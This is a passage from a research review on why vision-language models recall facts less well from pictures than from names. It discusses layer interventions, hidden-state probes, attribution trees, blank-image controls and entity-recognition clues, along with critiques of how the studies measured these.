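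The copied outputs come from the layers that retrieve facts, so they may already contain much of the answer. The random positions partly control for this, so the 19-point difference is more informative than the 35%. But even that difference is probably too high. The researchers chose the position they expected to push the model most strongly towards the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions, and they reported the range of layers that worked best. The experiment is good evidence that a LLaVA model can use facts from the early layers if it gets them, but weaker evidence that late recognition is the reason it normally doesn't use them.

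Another intervention tests the timing more directly. It copies the picture's internal states from later layers into earlier ones, so that the early MLPs can process them. This corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than the random insertions did. If late recognition were the whole problem, it should have helped more. But the test may have copied the states from layers that were too early. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it used layers 6 to 16, and Cohen and colleagues' swaps suggest that the model hasn't finished identifying the picture by then. The early MLPs may also be unable to use states that don't resemble the tokens of a name.

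In two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, Cohen and colleagues froze the picture's internal states at an early layer, so that later layers could read them but not process them further. The models could still identify some entities when the states were frozen at one of the first five layers. If late recognition caused the gap, the gap should have been smaller for these entities, but it was slightly larger, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 for the other entities in one version and 18.3 compared with 17.0 in the other. The researchers suggest that the picture's states contain the identity early on, but that it doesn't reach the question's tokens until the middle layers.

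### Predicting failures from hidden states

Ashok and colleagues found signs of the same delay in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. When the model answered a picture question wrongly, its answer gained probability at later layers than when it answered correctly. Its hidden states on those questions were also less similar to the ones it produced when given both the name and the picture.

The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states at layer 20 to predict which picture questions the model would get wrong. Its accuracy was between 92.55% and 99.34% on the four sets of pictures, compared with 52.80% to 81.46% for a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. These scores may be inflated because each question was paired with five pictures of the same entity. A random split would put near-copies in both the training and test data, so the probe could learn which questions the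 model fails. On OK-VQA, a separate set of picture questions that require outside knowledge, the probe's accuracy was 64.32%, compared with 51.34% for the same baseline.

A tester can use such a probe to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The usual alternative is to withhold answers whose tokens had low probability under the model. With that rule, the model answered 57.97% of OK-VQA questions (its coverage), and 42.08% of those answers were wrong. A probe trained only on the other sets raised coverage to 66.58% and lowered the error rate to 39.23%, so the share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 34% to 40%. On the everyday objects, dishes and landmarks, the probe raised both coverage and the error rate.

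Combining the probe with the usual rule gave more consistent but smaller gains. Across the four sets, average coverage rose 3.8 points, from 52.5% to 56.3%, while the error rate barely changed (27.6% to 27.3%). Ashok and colleagues report the gain in coverage as 7.87% "absolute", but that figure is the average of the relative gains.

### Naming the entity first

If the early layers need a name, the model can provide one by writing it. Each token it writes goes back through every layer as text, so the early MLPs can retrieve facts about the name even if they couldn't use the picture.

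Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a prompt that told models to describe the picture, identify the entity, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48%, scoring higher than its backbone. GPT-4o reached 79% whether given names or pictures, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's gap fell from 16 points to 8. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained five points from pictures, but its backbone also gained five from names, so the gap stayed at 18. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse from pictures, which the researchers attributed to less structured responses.

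Reasoning before answering also helps models recall facts when the question names the entity, as it did in Calderon and colleagues' text-only tests. A better measure of what naming the pictured entity adds is how much more reasoning helps with pictures than with names. The difference is 8 points for Pixtral-12B and 4 for both GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B had no gap to close, so even this extra gain isn't entirely due to the name. Describing the picture may have helped too.

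Asking the model to name the pictured entity in one prompt, then using that name in an ordinary question in the next, would isolate the effect. The model should give the right name on questions that pass the identification check, so its score should be close to its score when the question refers to the entity in text. This makes naming the entity first an effective remedy when a picture shows a single entity that the model can identify.

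Ashok and colleagues argue against relying on the model to name the pictured entity before answering. Writing the name takes extra tokens, and a model may rely on its own description over the picture when the two conflict. Text also conveys some visual knowledge poorly, such as how objects are arranged in space. Their strongest objection is that when a picture shows several things, the model may not name the one the question is about. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by using pictures with one main subject. The extra tokens matter less for current models that already reason before answering.

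### Model size, training and newer models

Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models and datasets will not close the gap, because it is wide in their strongest models. The results on model size mostly support this conclusion. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, the gap was larger in Pixtral-Large-124B than in Pixtral-12B (12 points versus 5) and larger in LLaVA-1.5-13B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B (16 versus 11). Cohen and colleagues found a smaller gap in a larger LLaVA model, but that model was also a newer version.

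How developers train the model seems to matter more. The native models lost at most four points. Qwen2.5-VL is an adapter model, but it was trained on over four trillion tokens of images and text, and it also lost little or nothing. This counts against the claim that more data won't help, at least if the extra data includes images. But Qwen2.5-VL differs from the LLaVA models in other ways, and no experiment has varied only the amount of training on images.

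A small average gap can also hide a larger loss of recall. Qwen2-VL's average gap on PopVQA is 4 points, but the model lost 12.5 points on celebrities and gained about 17 on paintings, where the picture probably helped it guess. Without the paintings, the average gap would be about 7 points. Gemma's gap of zero could also hide some loss of recall if other pictures contained useful hints.

No one appears to have published this comparison, with its identification check, for the leading models of 2026. The closest result for such models comes from *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which uses pictures of text rather than of entities to test whether a model can read the text and use it. GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower when images replaced ordinary text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower. Pictures can therefore still reduce a strong model's accuracy considerably, though not necessarily for the reasons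 that affected LLaVA.

Results for open models from 2026 suggest that recognition is now the larger problem. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B named only 35% of the entities in one set of photographs and 47% in another. It answered 6% and 11% of the questions correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question gave the name. All four scores are too low to show much about recall.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, provide better evidence from four open models of 9 to 30 billion parameters, all of which reason before answering. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors on questions about pictures came from misidentifying the entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Such models can name the entity in their reasoning before they answer. This may have removed much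 of the gap Cohen and colleagues found, but it doesn't help when the name is wrong.

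## Telling failure to recognise an image from failure to recall a fact

A wrong answer to a question about a photograph can mean that the model didn't recognise the person, or that it did but couldn't recall the fact. A right answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have worked it out from the photograph without recognising the person. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that a model can work out that a player in a French national team uniform speaks French, even if it has never seen him before. They left out questions that anyone could answer by looking, such as the colour of someone's eyes, but concede that this filter is "not bulletproof".

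### What a picture gives away

The uniform hints at the answer. Other details identify the entity, which matters less for a test of recall. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang and colleagues) describes a zoo with "Singapore Zoo" written on its entrance gate. A model that can read the sign doesn't need to know what the zoo looks like, so the question effectively names the entity, but the model still has to recall the fact about it. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,025 picture questions in English and Chinese, bans text that reveals the answer. That rule would allow the sign unless the question asked for the zoo's name.

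Typical scenery can also produce a right answer about the wrong entity. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) show a model a photograph of the Mukden Palace in Shenyang and ask which country it is in. The model mistakes it for the Forbidden City and answers "In Beijing", which counts as wrong. "China" would have counted as correct even though the model had misidentified the palace.

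SimpleVQA offers some evidence that this happens often. Cheng and colleagues compared accuracy on 569 of its harder questions, on simpler questions about what the pictures show (such as who the person is), and on the original questions with that information added.

| Model | Original question | What the picture shows | Original question with that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
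| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 probably answered some questions correctly without identifying the image, by using visible hints or guessing. If GPT-4o could answer the original question only when it identified the image, its accuracy on the images it identified would have been 99%, but its accuracy across the whole set was only 61.7% when the prompt said what the image showed. The corresponding figures for InternVL2.5 are 99% and 70.0%. However, strict grading of the identification question could produce a similar pattern.

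### Taking the picture away

The simplest control is to ask the question without the picture. Cheng and colleagues did this with eight models, which answered between 2.0% and 10.1% of the SimpleVQA questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 47.2% correctly with the picture and 5.2% without it. But it declined 63.2% of the questions without the picture, compared with 7.8% with it. Of the answers it attempted without the picture, 14.2% were right. If the questions it declined were about as easy to guess as the others, forcing it to answer would have raised its score without the picture to about 14.2%.

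Other models don't decline. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that frontier models given no image will describe one anyway and reason from the description. It defines a "mirage-score" as

$$\text{mirage-score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}}$$

On the popular visual benchmarks it tested, accuracy without the images exceeded the accuracy that the images added, so the scores were above one half. By the same formula, GPT-4o's score on SimpleVQA is only 0.11. The difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy across ten subject areas. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of its five models could answer without the image, though five models have five chances to guess right.

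*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes that a model without an image assumes the most likely image for the question and answers about that. If so, the blank-image score would measure how typical the right answer is, much as the prompt-only baseline does for text.

A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. For example, it might guess that a footballer speaks French and also recognise him when shown the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels responses by comparing the model's answers with and without the image, and for this reason it treats the label only as a proxy.

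A blank image also fails to control for the French uniform, because it removes the uniform along with the player. A question can pass this control and still be answerable by someone who doesn't recognise the player. A better control would be a photograph of an unknown person in the same uniform. If the model still answers "French", the uniform was enough to produce that answer. This swap is the visual equivalent of replacing Daniel Ceccaldi with an invented person whose name sounds just as Italian.

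### Adding a picture to a question that names the entity

A picture could also affect recall when the question already names the entity. A photograph of Oasis might help the model by confirming which Oasis the question is about, or by showing a venue. It might instead distract the model or have no effect. Researchers could isolate the effect by asking the same model the same question, with the band named each time, alongside no picture, a picture of Oasis, or a picture of another band. No published study appears to have done this for factual recall.

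The closest comparison, in SimpleVQA, is inconclusive. Three vision-language models scored between 61.7% and 70.0% when given both the picture and information about what it showed. Four other models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 51.5% and 62.7% when given the information without the picture. Since the models differed, the gap in scores could come from them rather than from the picture.

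*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that a picture can distract a model. It studied how images interfere with text tasks and text with image tasks, using general-knowledge and science questions among others. Telling the model to work out what the image shows and what the question asks before answering did not solve the problem. The paper attributes this to the way models combine the two kinds of input, not to a lack of reasoning. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the distraction may be larger or smaller when a model has to produce the answer itself.

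### The attribution tree

Vo and colleagues combine several of these controls to classify each picture question by where the model failed. Their "attribution tree" asks four things in order:

1. Does the model recognise the entity in the picture?
2. If not, did damage to the picture cause this?
3. If it does recognise the entity, does it answer the question correctly?
4. If not, does it answer correctly once the question names the entity?

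The table follows a photograph of Oasis, with the question about the club where the band played their first gig, down each branch.

| Outcome | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Says that the band in a clear photograph is not Oasis |
| Visual-evidence failure | Recognises Oasis in the clear photograph but not in a blurred copy |
| Success | Recognises Oasis and answers "the Boardwalk" |
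| Unrecallable fact | Recognises Oasis but answers "the Haçienda", then "the Boardwalk" when the question says "Oasis" |
| Unknown fact | Recognises Oasis but answers "the Haçienda" both times |

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They began with 6,300 questions from PopVQA and 4,400 from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They dropped yes/no and either/or questions, then replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of the four models still got right. Together, the two filters removed 23% of the PopVQA questions and 52% of the iNaturalist ones, leaving 4,863 and 2,116.

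The white-canvas filter removes many questions that are easy to guess, so the remaining questions are harder than average. It is more likely to remove questions with common answers, such as "China", even if the models had stored the facts. The filter therefore probably raises the share of questions about facts the models don't know.

Both collections consist mostly of clear photographs, so Vo and colleagues created damaged ones. They took pictures that a model recognised and degraded them in four steps of blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. The first copy that the model no longer recognised became an example of visual-evidence failure. They kept only as many of these examples as there were unknown entities, so the frequency of visual-evidence failure in the test cannot be used to estimate how often poor photographs cause errors in practice.

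### What counts as recognition

To pass the recognition check, the model must say "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the right entity and "no" for three others of the same kind. A model that answers at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, passes once in 16 tries. One that always says "yes" never passes. If a model says "yes" with probability $p$ whatever the picture shows, its chance of passing is

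$$p(1-p)^3$$

The model's chance of passing is highest at $p = 0.25$, at about 10.5%. The check can also fail a model that recognises the entity. If each of the four answers has an independent 95% chance of being right, the model passes 81% of the time.

A bigger concern is that the question Vo and colleagues use to check recognition includes the name. They avoided open questions because aliases, partial names and broader categories made the answers difficult to grade. But a model that can confirm a name might not come up with it on its own, and the original question doesn't include the name. Both Venhoff and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues had models identify the picture themselves, which is harder.

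The other three names are random choices from a broad group, such as insects or celebrities. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer places a moth on the east coast of North America, but the model then identifies it as a Pale Tussock Moth, which lives in Europe and Asia. If the other names were a beetle, a grasshopper and a butterfly, the model could pass without distinguishing one tussock moth from another, and its answer about location may have been correct for an American relative. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while representing the entity too coarsely to answer the question.

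After a picture has been damaged, the test repeats only the question whose correct answer is "yes", so a model that answers "yes" for any blurry picture would count as still recognising the entity.

### How often each outcome occurs

The table shows the range across the four models, leaving out the damaged pictures.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
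| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success, best model | 34.9% | 20.8% |

Unknown facts were usually the largest group. Judging from the ends of these ranges, naming the entity corrected between a sixth and just over a third of wrong answers about entities that the model recognised.

The rest are labelled "unknown", which means only that the model failed with the name as well as with the picture. When Calderon and colleagues gave models the source passage to complete, the strongest ones supplied many facts they had missed in ordinary questions that named the entity. Such facts would be labelled unknown under this scheme, although Calderon and colleagues would class them as recall failures. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels don't prove whether a model encodes a fact or show what caused an error. An error may have several sources,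 or one that the tree doesn't test.

### What naming the entity repairs

The label "unrecallable" seems to mean that the model has stored a fact but can't recall it from the picture, though a fact can get this label for at least three other reasons.

Although the model confirmed the entity's name when the check suggested it, it may not have identified the entity when it answered the original question. If so, supplying the name corrects a failure to recognise the image, not a failure to recall the fact.

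A model may also guess the answer from the name. One of the paper's sample questions shows the Gerasimov Institute of Cinematography and asks which country it is in. A model that has learned nothing about the institute could still infer Russia from "Gerasimov". The white-canvas test doesn't remove such questions, because it uses the version of the question without the name. Asking about an invented institute with an equally Russian name would show how often the model can guess.

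The third possibility is chance. Some answers would change with any new wording, and because only wrong answers get a second question, the test counts changes from wrong to right but not from right to wrong. Repeating the question in different words, still without the name, would show how many answers change with the wording alone. The one-way count also means that the net loss from using a picture must be smaller than the share of unrecallable facts suggests, unless adding the name never makes a right answer wrong.

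The picture stays in the prompt when the name is added. If a wrong answer then becomes correct, the new answer could depend on both, so it doesn't show that the model would have answered correctly from the name alone.

### Predicting the failure and choosing a remedy

Vo and colleagues trained a probe for each of the four decisions on the model's hidden states from before it began to answer. They report PR-AUC, which is high when a probe ranks the examples it should find above the others. A random ranking scores about the share of such examples in the data, so each decision has its own baseline.

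| Decision | Best probe | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or damaged picture? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will it answer correctly? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The first two probes worked best on the hidden state at the end of the image, and the last two on the states at the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that the model processes the image first and combines it with the question later.

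The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could separate the damaged pictures from the unknown entities by detecting blur. All the damaged pictures are blurred and noisy, while the unknown entities come from clear photographs. Damaged pictures that the model still recognises would be a fairer comparison.

The last probe matters most for recall, and its signal, which Vo and colleagues describe as weak, may be stronger than they suggest. A random score of 49.8 implies about as many unrecallable facts as unknown ones, but based on the outcome shares, unrecallable facts make up at most about 36% of the two combined. The probe that used the picture's hidden states scored only 33.2 on this decision, well below random, and was similarly low for all four models. Such low scores would make more sense if the true random score were nearer 30. Even so, the probe trained on PopVQA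 scored only 50.8 on iNaturalist.

The researchers then used the predictions to choose a remedy, which GPT-5 carried out before the original model answered again:

| Predicted failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | GPT-5 repairs the picture |
| Unknown entity | GPT-5 identifies and describes the entity |
| Unrecallable fact | The model identifies the entity, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question |
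| Unknown fact | GPT-5 supplies one to three relevant facts |

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and question set. It went from 31.0% to 63.9% for Gemma on PopVQA and from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist.

Little of this gain is evidence of better recall. In most of the combinations, the largest part of it came from facts predicted to be unknown, where the facts GPT-5 supplied could include the answer. Accuracy was also compared only before and after the remedies, not against a version that gives every question the same remedy. Supplying facts for every question might have worked just as well, so the gain doesn't show that matching the remedy to the failure helps. The remedy for unrecallable facts is more informative, because the name comes from the model being tested and GPT-5 adds no facts.

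The starting scores are also hard to reconcile with the outcome shares. Llama succeeded on 20.8% of iNaturalist questions in the first analysis, but its accuracy before the remedies was 12.1%. Adding the damaged pictures and counting them all as wrong would lower the 20.8% only to about 18%.

### The visual clues behind recognition

Min and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which step fails. Misidentification caused about three quarters of the errors in their tests, whereas unknown entities made up at most about 31% of the unsuccessful cases in Vo and colleagues' results.

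Both findings could be right. Min and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each wrong response, including its reasoning, had settled on a different entity. A model whose reasoning reads "some kind of tussock moth, probably American" could fail this test and still answer "yes" to "Pale Tussock Moth". They also used different questions, the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a set about named entities in pictures. Naming the entity corrected most of the answers where the model had misidentified it, so the models had evidently stored many of these facts or could guess them from the name. Running both recognition checks on the same pictures would show how much of the disagreement comes from how recognition is defined.

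Min and colleagues also tested what helps a model recognise an entity. They found that successful reasoning often included a distinctive detail, which they call an "entity-recall clue". In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys identifies one as Saint Peter. A model that missed the keys identified the men as scholars. Unlike the French uniform, which directly indicates a fact about the entity, the keys only identify the entity, so the model still has to recall the fact that the question asks for.

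The main experiment used pictures from ViQuAE and PopVQA that a model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so it could recognise the entity, but not reliably. The experiment inserted a clue, a general description of the picture or nothing into one line of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name. The model then continued from that point eight times.

| Text inserted | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
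|---|---|---|
| Clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

These gains are relative to a baseline where nothing is inserted. The baseline matters because a model that is right in some of its attempts will often correct itself if it tries again. The naming test in the attribution tree has no equivalent baseline.

The clues are strong hints, though. A language model that had the correct name proposed them. A second model removed any that were not visible in the image or that gave the name away, and kept a clue only if it could name the entity from the clue's text alone. The general descriptions did not have to pass this last check. The experiment therefore shows, as expected, that a written hint sufficient to identify the entity helps more than an ordinary description, much as a distinctive proper noun helps in quizbowl. It doesn't show that the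 tested model would benefit as much from finding the detail on its own.

A training experiment comes closer to showing this. Min and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models to name entities in pictures, rewarding them for correct names and for mentioning a clue in their reasoning. None of the entities in the test pictures appeared in training. Recognition improved by 1.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for the 9-billion-parameter one, compared with 1.2 points for both when the reward depended only on the name. In one case, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model mistook the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee because of its shape. After training, it correctly identified the lake from the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end.

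Accuracy on factual questions about pictures also rose, by 2.0 and 1.6 points for the two models, although the training included no such questions. With the simpler reward, it rose by 1.4 and 0.7 points. The clues therefore account for less than a point of each model's gain, and scores on single question sets varied by about as much between runs.
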